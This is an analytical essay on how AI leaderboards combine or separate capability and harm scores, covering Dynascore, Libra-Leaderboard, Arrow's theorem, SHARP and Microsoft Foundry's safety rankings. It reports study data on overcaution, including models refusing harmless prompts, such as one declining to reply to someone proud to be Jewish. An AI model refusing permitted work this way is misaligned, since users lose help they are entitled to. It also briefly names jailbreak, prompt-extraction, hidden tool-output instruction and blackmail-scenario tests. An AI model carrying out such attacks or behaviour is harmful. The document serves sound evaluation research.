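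Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tests. Four tests rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tests rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. Then a fourth model joins that is worse than model 2 on every test but better than model 1 on three of them. Model 2 now has 19 wins out of 27 and model 1 has 16, so the tie is broken even though no test has changed its order of the original three. (The paper prints 17 wins for model 1, a slip that does not affect the result.)

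### Dynascore puts a price on each property

An operator could try to derive an exchange rate from the models themselves instead of choosing one. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) did this for a Facebook AI leaderboard that measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Its Dynascore converts every property into units of performance in three steps.

First, they sort the models by performance and compare each model xᵢ with the next one down. For a property M, they divide the gap in M by the gap in performance:

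MRS = |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |perf(xᵢ) − perf(xᵢ₊₁)|

MRS stands for marginal rate of substitution, the economist's term for how much of one good a person would give up to get more of another. Second, they average these ratios over all neighbouring pairs, which gives the average rate, AMRS. Third, they divide each property by its rate and take a weighted sum:

Dynascore(x) = Σ w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M, perf)

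By default, performance gets half the weight and the other properties split the rest equally, so fairness gets 12.5% when there are five properties. Ma and colleagues did not weight all the properties equally because that would favour useless models that are very fast and need almost no memory.

In our example, the gaps between neighbours give ratios of 20/6, 15/6 and 2/8, which average about 2.03, so each harm-test point is worth roughly half a capability point. With equal weights, C ranks first with 62.4, just 0.7 points ahead of B at 61.7, followed by A at 59.8 and D at 58.9.

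The rate is meant to approximate what users would accept, but it comes from what developers have built. For speed or memory that may be a reasonable first guess, since buyers can reject a slow model. It's a much weaker guess for harm, which often falls on people who never chose the model. If developers give up a lot of safety for each point of capability, the rate is large and a point of safety counts for little in the score. Ma and colleagues also warn that the scores change as models join. If a version of E with a capability of 69 and a harm-test score of 0 is added, the average rate jumps from 2 to almost 26 and A wins easily.

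The fairness measure in the Dynascore shows another way a composite score can go wrong. It checks whether a model's prediction stays the same when names and pronouns in the test items are changed, such as "James" to "Jamal". A baseline that always gave the most common label got a perfect 100, because it ignored the text. In judging whether reviews were positive or negative, this baseline scored only 36 for performance, against 53 for an older program called FastText, yet it finished ahead on the Dynascore, by 57.9 to 57.4. Harm tests that ignore over-refusal have the same weakness, because a model that refused every request would do well on them.

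Ma and colleagues rejected the more familiar z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a result is from the average. One of their models, T5, used far more memory than the others, and averaging z-scores would have ranked it below the same useless baseline on several tasks.

### Libra-Leaderboard measures the distance to a perfect model

Few leaderboards try to combine capability and harm as directly as *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated 26 models from 14 organisations. Its safety half drew on 57 datasets, which covered openly harmful requests, disguised ones and conflicting instructions. They also included harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, so a model could not get full marks by refusing everything.

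For the overall score they rejected the simple average, because it rewards a gain on one side as much as a gain on both. They also rejected the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), under which a very high score on one side can make up for a poor one on the other. With performance x and safety y, both between 0 and 1, they chose

score = 1 − √( ((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2 )

This measures how close a model comes to the ideal point (1, 1). Our models score 0.71 (A), 0.82 (B), 0.84 (C) and 0.79 (D). C ranks first again, but B is now second and D third, the reverse of their order under the simple average. D's 30-point shortfall on capability lowers its score more than B's two moderate shortfalls lower B's.

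The formula weights capability and harm in proportion to how far each score is from perfect, although it has no explicit weights. Model A is 10 points short on capability and 40 short on the harm test, so one more harm-test point helps it four times as much as one more capability point. Model C is 22 points short on capability and 5 short on the harm test, so one more capability point helps it over four times as much as one more harm-test point. This gives each developer a reason to work on their model's weaker side. The weighting also depends on how difficult the tests are. If nearly every model gets close to full marks on the harm test, the remaining differences in the combined score come almost entirely from capability.

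About a third of Libra's safety tasks had average scores above 0.9, while the hardest averaged 0.31. The overall score can also hide a weakness on a specific task. The top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most safety tasks but poorly on one about extracting prompts.

### Harm tests on which all models score alike

In a weighted mean, the gap between two models is

w × (gap in capability) + (1 − w) × (gap on the harm test)

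If the models score alike on the harm test, the second term is close to zero whatever the weight. Suppose our four models scored 98, 98.5, 99 and 99 on an easier harm test. With half the weight on harm, the composites would be 94.0, 91.3, 88.5 and 84.5, the same order as capability alone. An operator could then truthfully say that safety counts for half the score, even though it doesn't change the ranking. B would overtake A only if harm had more than 92% of the weight.

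In Dynaboard's sentiment results, the five most accurate models had fairness scores between 93.3 and 94.1, and their order by Dynascore was the same as their order by accuracy.

*Ratings and rankings* measures a component's importance by how much the composite score's variation would be expected to fall if that component were held fixed. A component that hardly varies therefore has almost no importance. The paper found that in most cases no choice of weights would give every component the importance the composite's designers wanted.

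*Purely analytic composites* (2026) points out that even after an operator has standardised every component to have the same spread, equal weights do not produce equal contributions, because components that correlate with the rest contribute more. For example, an equally weighted composite might combine nine standardised capability tests with a standardised harm test that correlates with none of them. If the correlation between each pair of capability tests is 0.7, close to the median rank correlation that Epoch AI found among its benchmarks, each capability test contributes 1 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.6 units to the variance of the total, and the harm test contributes 1. The harm test has 10% of the weight but accounts for less than 2% of the variance (1/60.4).

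Rescaling can cause the opposite problem. Min-max rescaling stretches the scores of 98, 98.5, 99 and 99 to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, so with equal weights C wins because of a one-point lead that may be due to chance. C also wins under Dynascore, because the average rate becomes tiny and dividing by it makes each point on the harm test count for much more. If all models had the same harm-test score, both formulas would divide by zero. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

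### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining people's preferences that also applies to some leaderboards. If tests take the place of voters and models the place of candidates, an operator might want four things:

- The method works for any combination of test rankings.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
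- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, and other models make no difference.

Arrow proved that with three or more models, no method of combining several rankings into one can meet all of these conditions. If capability and harm are the only two rankings, and the operator keeps every condition except that both must count, the overall ranking has to follow either capability or harm throughout, with the other measure at most breaking ties. Mean win rate counts both measures, but it lets the order of two models depend on which other models are included.

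Zhang and Hardt note that the theorem does not apply to methods that use the scores themselves. The plain weighted mean and Libra's formula both calculate a model's score from its own results, so adding E would not change the order of A, B, C and D. Min-max rescaling also starts from scores, but it makes each model's result depend on the other models again, through the lowest and highest values. A drawback of using scores is that someone has to decide how many harm-test points a capability point is worth. Zhang and Hardt add that a test with a wide spread of scores can dominate an average, and that progress on easy tests raises an average more than equally impressive progress on hard ones.

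Arrow's result rules out a method of combining tests that works in all cases. In many cases the tests agree well enough that the problem never arises, so not every combined ranking is unstable or arbitrary. Capability tests can also conflict with each other in the same way, so the result is not a specific argument against including harm.

### The more tests disagree, the less stable the ranking

Zhang and Hardt measured how serious the problem is in practice. They define a benchmark's diversity as the extent to which its tests disagree about the order of the models. For n tests and m models,

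diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 if all tests give the same order and close to 1 if the orders look random. In our example, every model's two ranks add up to 5, so S is 0 and diversity is 1.

They then looked for changes that should not affect the ranking but do. In seven benchmarks that average scores across tests, they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the test less weight. They used a search program to look for the combination of these changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

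The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged TruthfulQA with five capability tests, had a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case the program found, 54% of pairs changed order and one of the 100 models moved about 85 places. When every test kept at least half its answers, so that no weight was less than half of any other, 13% of pairs still changed order and one model moved about 45 places. These are deliberate worst cases, so an ordinary change of weights would usually affect the ranking less.

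For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of models and then added lower-ranked ones. In over half of the benchmarks, adding these could move some leading model by at least half the length of the ranking. The link with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61, perhaps partly because the researchers had to estimate missing scores. None of these experiments directly tested adding harm scores to capability scores. But if a harm test orders models differently from the capability tests, it adds diversity, and these results suggest that the ranking will become less stable.

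In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied when this trouble can be avoided, using 23 language models and 57 school and university subjects. They first counted one model as beating another if it did better on more of the measures. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. No ranking can agree with all three results. The researchers found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging ranks instead avoids circles, but in 44 subjects they could reverse the order of two models by adding a third. In world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth.

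Majority comparison works well, however, if the models can be placed along a line so that each measure has one top model and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. Our four models fit this pattern in the order A, B, C, D, with the top model on capability at one end and the top model on the harm test at the other. If we add price as a third measure, and it ranks the models B, C, D, A, then B beats every other model by two measures to one, and the full order is B, C, D, A. No other model can change the order of any two, because majority comparison uses only the results for that pair.

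Gordienko and colleagues found that majority comparison gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the cases they tested, mostly with small groups of models, against 66.64% for random rankings. The rate depended on how much the measures differed, from 100% with three versions of accuracy to 80.84% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. If no consistent ranking exists, they recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the operator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On another collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that left out some of the models.

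Their measures were accuracy and efficiency, so it is still unclear whether harm tests behave as well. Majority comparison also has a disadvantage for harm. With nine capability tests and one harm test, the harm result can matter only if the capability tests split five to four. Even then, a 35-point gap on the harm test counts the same as a 1-point gap.

Rankings built from votes, such as Arena's, can also hide a minority's preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that when voters fundamentally disagree, giving each model a single strength score, as the Bradley–Terry method does, may not represent what people want. Suppose 60% of voters rank our models by capability and 40% rank them by the harm test. The more capable model then wins every contest 60 to 40, so the ranking is A, B, C, D, and the model that 40% of voters like best comes last. The paper draws on social choice theory,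 the study of collective decisions, for methods that give a large group of voters with shared preferences a fair share of the top places.

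## Should harm be reported separately?

The first argument for reporting harm separately is that a leaderboard's operator decides how much capability and harm each count toward a composite score. In the worked example, capability had 80% of the weight, and model A came first because its lead in capability outweighed its worse result on the harm test. A school choosing a tutor for children might reject that trade-off, but it would need to see both scores to know that the operator had made it.

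### What a combined score hides

Harm rarely affects all groups equally, and a combined score does not show which groups are affected most. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on prompts that included hateful and harmless statements about different groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to reply to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the answer might seem discriminatory. Rates of harmful answers also varied by group. Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group in the study.

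A result like Airavata's has little effect on a composite score. Suppose prompts about mental disability make up a tenth of a harm test, and that test counts for 20% of the composite. A 9% failure rate on those prompts would then lower the composite by 0.18 points.

A composite score also applies one set of values to every reader, but people disagree about how serious a harm is and how much capability would justify it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes research in which men rated the same AI responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberal and White participants did. Labeling each answer by majority vote discards these differences, and the minority may include the people most exposed to the harm.

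Sometimes the values conflict so directly that an average score makes no sense. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, give the example of image-captioning software. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene. Some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing gender at all. One test could reward correct guesses and another not guessing, but neither group could learn from the average whether the software suited them.

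### A leaderboard's utility and a practitioner's

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue for separate figures using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat both practitioners and leaderboards as consumers of models, which lets them compare what a leaderboard rewards with what practitioners need.

A model's utility to a leaderboard depends only on its rank. If the model's accuracy rises from 85% to 87% but it stays in tenth place, that utility does not change, even though practitioners who use the model get fewer wrong answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple program scores 78%, a small neural network 81% and the large leading model 92%. Some practitioners would be happy with a light model that scored 85%, but its developer would get no credit for it at the top of the ranking.

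Most leaderboards in 2020 ignored how much a model costs to run and how long it takes to answer, though both matter to practitioners. A model could therefore rank first and be useless to someone who could not afford to run it. Fairness and robustness to unusual inputs also matter to people who deploy a model, but do not affect its rank.

The argument works best for drawbacks that affect practitioners themselves. If a model gives worse answers about disabled people, the company using it may never find out. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that practitioners value fairness, especially when they deploy systems, but their opinion paper does not measure how much practitioners would give up for it.

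### Letting users choose the weights

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy all practitioners, because they want different things. They propose that leaderboards require developers to publish figures such as model size, speed, energy efficiency and performance for the worst-off group. Users could then set their own weights, filter out models that failed their criteria and re-rank the rest. Dynaboard, the Facebook AI leaderboard that produced the Dynascore, let users adjust the weights.

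Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool for Arena's votes in *Who Defines "Best"?*. They sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models into 53 categories of prompt, from web design to cooking. Users pick the categories that matter to them, give each a weight and see a new ranking. They can also read example prompts to check what a category contains.

Their data suggest that the weights can matter a lot. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the overall ranking leans towards the needs of software developers. In most categories, the order of models was close to the overall order, but the ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

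User-set weights still depend on what the operator has measured. Jung and colleagues re-weighted votes by topic, but no choice of topics produces a harm score. Even on mathematics questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Ten people with experience of AI models or research tried the tool in interviews. Their responses suggest it can help a motivated person think about a choice, but a study of that size can't show how many practitioners would set weights.

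*Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes a way to represent different values in one ranking without asking anyone for weights. The ranking must be locally stable, which means that for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the top k to every model inside it. In the earlier example, where 60% of voters ranked the four models by capability and 40% by the harm test, the order A, B, C, D is not locally stable, because the 40% prefer D to all of the top three and 40% is more than a third. The order A, B, D, C is locally stable. The method gives no say to people who are harmed by a model but don't use it.

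### Separate figures are easy to ignore

Practitioners can easily miss a harm ranking on a separate page, such as Arena's Alignment Index. HELM's researchers similarly worried that toxicity would become a second-class measure. By 2020, the StereoSet leaderboard already ranked language models by how little they relied on stereotypes, but it could influence only people who knew about it and looked at it.

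Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose putting the figures on the leaderboard people already use and requiring them for entry, since developers otherwise have little reason to report them. This supports side-by-side reporting more than a separate leaderboard. Side-by-side reporting does not guarantee that anyone reads the extra columns. The natural language benchmark SNLI listed each model's size next to its accuracy without using size in the ranking, and most of the models on it were still large.

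Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky point out that people favour a leaderboard's order whatever caveats come with it. They suggest displays that deliberately slow down the choice of a top model. This habit also weakens the case for a composite score, because people who follow the order without reading the caveats will adopt the operator's weights without noticing. Users would have to do less with a default filter on harm than with a column or an adjustable weight, since models below the minimum would be hidden unless someone chose to show them. But the operator would again be setting the standard for everyone.

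### A model that refuses everything

A ranking by attack success rate rewards blanket refusal, so it needs a measure of over-refusal as well. Al Hasan and Biswas calculate two rates, and lower is better for both:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt)

These are their results for five models on OR-Bench, a benchmark known for harmless prompts that look dangerous:

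| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon ranks best on harmful compliance alone, but it refuses nearly twelve times as many harmless prompts as Qwen, which is only 0.16 points behind. A model that refuses often can still be unsafe. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones.

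Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similar result for 72 models given harmful and harmless instructions for a robot. The rank correlation between breaking safety rules and over-refusal was −0.099. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

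*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found the opposite. Its software writes new test prompts, basing the harmful ones on records of real AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia. The scores it lists for 14 models give a rank correlation of about −0.78 between handling harmful prompts safely and answering harmless ones. Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful prompts but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered all the harmless prompts but responded safely to 55.5% of the harmful ones.

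The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. SSP-Bench favours prompts on which models differ. These are likely to be borderline, so a more cautious model does better on the harmful prompts and worse on the harmless ones. When prompts are more clearly harmful or harmless, a model can do well on both. Some models did well on both in SSP-Bench too, including GPT-5, which scored 96.9% on harmful prompts and 92.8% on harmless ones. A harm ranking should report the over-refusal rate alongside the harm score. If the two are unrelated, a good harm score doesn't show how usable the model is, and if models with better harm scores refuse more harmless prompts, the ranking rewards excessive caution.

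Poor scoring formulas can reward a model that makes no distinctions at all. R-Judge, a benchmark for agents, asks models to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

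F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, and five scored lower than this program, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, avoids this problem because it gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

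### Do harm tests mostly measure capability?

A separate harm ranking would add little if it put models in the same order as a capability ranking. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how often this happens. They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models. After rescaling each benchmark to have the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. With B for the rescaled scores and v for the weights,

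capability score of model i = Σ B_ij × v_j

where the sum runs over the benchmarks j. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. They treated anything below 0.40 as low.

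| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Pleasing voters, which some researchers treat as alignment | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around a model's refusals | −0.31 |
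| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. A separate leaderboard based on ETHICS would mostly repeat the capability ranking, but the jailbreak and stereotype tests gave information that a capability ranking did not. WMDP's large negative correlation with capability is almost inevitable, because the benchmark treats a kind of knowledge as dangerous.

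A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that give too little information to answer and questions that give enough. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the first type and 0.77 for the second, which mainly tests reading. Ren and colleagues found that developers still reported results on the second type as evidence of safety.

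Studies from 2025 and 2026 used newer models and mostly found weak links between capability and harmful behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the worst for safety.

Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with three other results. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the last two comparisons from 21 models to about 40, the correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. With so few models, these changes could be due to chance. The researchers had earlier seen a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores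 disappear when they went from seven models to 18. The results give little reason to expect a more capable model to be safer, but they are too uncertain to show that it is more dangerous.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026), a benchmark on human rights in people's lives, covers 15 models, including some of the most recent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. GPT-6.1 Sol led on capability by 0.54 points, but its harm score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

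Harm tests can also favour weak models. AgentHarm gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets a safer score than one that succeeds. In Wang, Han and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, the small Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, with 0.89 out of 1. But it was among the worst at resisting instructions hidden in its tools' output, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of safe records as safe. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was unable to carry out some of the tasks.

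Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. If the correlation is high, the capability ranking already contains most of the information in the safety score, and someone choosing a model would do better to spend money on tests that could change the ranking. The property itself still matters, since a hospital needs truthful answers whether they come from special training or from general ability.

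### A harm ranking is also a composite

Moving harm to its own leaderboard removes the need to weigh harm against capability, but someone still has to decide how to weigh different harms against each other. For example, they must decide how much privacy matters relative to bias, or whether refusing to answer a harmless medical question is as bad as giving some help with a scam.

SSP-Bench shows how adding different harm tests can produce a misleading total. Deniz and colleagues compared their results with aiXamine, an existing leaderboard whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two use a classifier to check whether its output contains harmful language. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ:

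τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The τ between aiXamine's safety score and the new prompts was −0.016, so about half of all pairs of models were in the same order, as expected by chance. Using only the seven refusal tests raised τ to 0.670, with about 84% of pairs in the same order. Models that wrote long answers instead of refusing tended to lose points on the refusal tests and gain them on the other two, so the differences cancelled out in the safety score.

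The result depends partly on what counts as the right answer. Deniz and colleagues' safety prompts test refusal, so it isn't surprising that refusal tests predict the results better than tests of harmful language do. They also looked at HELM-Safety, whose average includes a test of over-refusal. On the ten models they could compare, the full average had a τ of 0.600 with the new results, while the refusal tests alone had 0.511. Averaging the different tests therefore didn't visibly reduce agreement with the new results, even though the over-refusal test alone had a τ of −0.511.

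A single score can also hide differences within one kind of harm. On SSP-Bench's privacy test, GPT-5 revealed no personal data when prompts were written as database queries, but it revealed personal data in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase a confidential record. A company planning to use GPT-5 to summarise patient files would need the second figure, which an overall privacy score would not show.

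Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky therefore want to abandon fairness leaderboards. They would keep the benchmarks but group them into suites, each chosen to cover the harms relevant to a task, and would not calculate a total score. For a model that helps to award scholarships, one test could check whether changing an applicant's race changes the decision, and others could do the same for gender or for race and gender together. A college that must ignore race by law and a fund meant to increase diversity could use the same results to choose different models.

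They also see a danger in optimising for a single metric. A developer can equalise results between groups by making the model worse for most of them. A developer who minimises a score for vulgar language may also remove slurs that a community has reclaimed and uses harmlessly. A suite of tests makes such side effects easier to spot if it tests for them. They think existing suites fall short because these often reuse multiple-choice tests to judge free text, focus on stereotypes and miss other harms, such as the erasure of a group.

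Users of a suite have to weigh the results themselves. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky expect practitioners to study examples, consult experts and affected groups, and justify their priorities. A large hospital might do that, but a programmer picking a model for a weekend project probably will not. The paper does allow specialised leaderboards for applications that experts understand well, if the operator explains which values shaped the order. A separate harm ranking for tutoring software could meet these conditions, but a universal ranking by "safety" would have difficulty doing so.

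### Averages and worst cases

Even a ranking of one harm has to turn many answers into one number, usually an average. This treats a hundred slightly rude replies like one disastrous reply and 99 perfect ones. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, propose looking at the worst cases instead. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and used three AI models to judge each answer for bias, fairness, ethics and reliability of information. (Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11.)

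Each answer gets a score h from 0 to 1 on each of the four dimensions, and higher means more harm. SHARP combines them as

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

and then takes L = −ln(1 − H), which spreads out the highest values. An answer with 0.5 for bias, 0.2 for fairness, 0 for ethics and 0.1 for reliability has an H of 0.64 and an L of 1.02. SHARP's main result for a model is the average L of its worst 5% of answers, about 45 prompts. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk and use it for rare, large losses.

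| Model | Average L | Average L of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

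Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their table does not support this. The models are in the same order by average and by worst case, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and no two models with similar averages come close to a twofold difference in their worst cases. The relative spread is also wider for the averages, where the highest is nearly 14 times the lowest, than for the worst cases, where it is five times the lowest.

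SHARP's idea is sound, though these results don't illustrate it well. Two models could both average 0.5 on 100 prompts, one by scoring 0.5 every time and the other by scoring 10 on five prompts and 0 on the rest. Only a figure for the worst cases would distinguish them. Abhishek and colleagues recommend setting a limit on that figure. The first five models in the table would pass a limit of 4, but the same five would also pass a limit of 0.6 on the ordinary average.

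SHARP still has the problem of combining harms, because its formula fixes how bias and unreliable information add up, but it also reports the four dimensions separately. It does not measure over-refusal, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that a model may score low because it refuses or dodges the question. Their ranking would therefore need a measure of usefulness beside it.

### What each side assumes about users

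The case for a composite score rests on two assumptions. The first is that people follow the main ranking and seldom look further, so harm can affect their choice only by changing that ranking. The second is that the operator's weights are close enough to those that users, or the people affected by the model, would want. With a composite, users who already compare several measures lose figures they would have used.

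Separate reporting requires more of users, who have to find the harm figures, understand them well enough to notice when the over-refusal rate is missing, and be willing to give up some capability or pay more for a safer model. If users set the weights themselves, they also need to know roughly how much capability they would trade for less harm. A threshold is easier to use, but someone still has to set it.

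Users' willingness to act on harm scores is the hardest of these to assume when the harm falls on other people. A user who gives harm no weight will rank models by capability alone, and someone who wants help with fraud could use a harm ranking to find a model that will provide it. Separate scores can still help employers, regulators or journalists put pressure on that user or on the developer, but this is different from helping users make better-informed choices.

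Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest inferring what practitioners value from the models they use, an approach economists call revealed preference. They caution that usage figures are often private and that people may choose without full information. Users of a popular but harmful model may not mind the harm, or they may never have seen a measure of it, and usage data alone cannot show which.

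## How have separate harm and social-impact leaderboards been built?

Practitioners can act on a harm ranking only if they see it while choosing a model. Microsoft has come closest to arranging this. Its Foundry service lets companies browse, compare and deploy AI models from a catalogue. Since June 2025 the catalogue has ranked models by safety as well as quality, cost and speed.

### Microsoft ranks safety where customers choose models

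Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced three features: a safety leaderboard, a chart of quality against safety, and five rankings for particular risks. Customers can use the chart to apply a threshold rule, and can sort a single table by quality, safety, speed or estimated cost. Foundry therefore ranks safety separately and also reports it beside quality, but leaves it out of the quality index, which is a plain average of accuracy on eight capability benchmarks.

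The safety score comes from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful output in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. Microsoft sends the requests to each model and uses HarmBench's evaluators to decide whether the model complied. The score is an attack success rate, so lower is better.

The original HarmBench disguises its harmful requests with 16 methods of attack, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, but Microsoft sends them to the models directly. Microsoft also turns off Foundry's filters, which normally block some harmful prompts and answers. Turning them off makes it easier to compare the models themselves, but customers usually deploy a model with filters on. Suppose one model complied with 20% of harmful requests and another with 5%, and the filters caught nine in ten of the harmful answers from each. With filters on, harmful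 answers would get through for 2% and 0.5% of requests, so the gap between the models would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5.

The five rankings for particular risks do not all measure harm, and a high score does not mean the same thing in each:

| Ranking | Test and metric | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | HarmBench, attack success rate | The model complies more often |
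| Harmful requests with added context | HarmBench, attack success rate | The model complies more often |
| Copyright violations | HarmBench, attack success rate | The model complies more often |
| Toxicity detection | ToxiGen, F1 | The model is better at recognising hate speech |
| Sensitive knowledge | WMDP, accuracy | The model knows more that could help an attacker |

ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell toxic sentences about 13 minority groups from harmless ones. This skill is useful to a company that moderates online comments, but a model could be excellent at recognising hate speech and still write it on request.

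WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause mass harm. A customer who assumed the highest score was best, as it is for toxicity detection, would pick the model with the most dangerous knowledge. The lowest scorer may simply be a weak model, since Ren and colleagues found that WMDP results are closely linked to capability. WMDP is also the only one of these tests that Microsoft runs with its filters on. The filters screen for violence, self-harm, sexual content, hate and unfairness, so they probably have little effect on questions about chemistry or computer security.

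The main safety score can confuse readers too. In describing its method, Microsoft treats a lower attack success rate as better, but in its customer guide it says that a higher safety score is better and that the best models are near the top-right corner of the chart. The chart presumably subtracts the rate from 1, so that 5% becomes 0.95, but Microsoft does not explain this in the guide.

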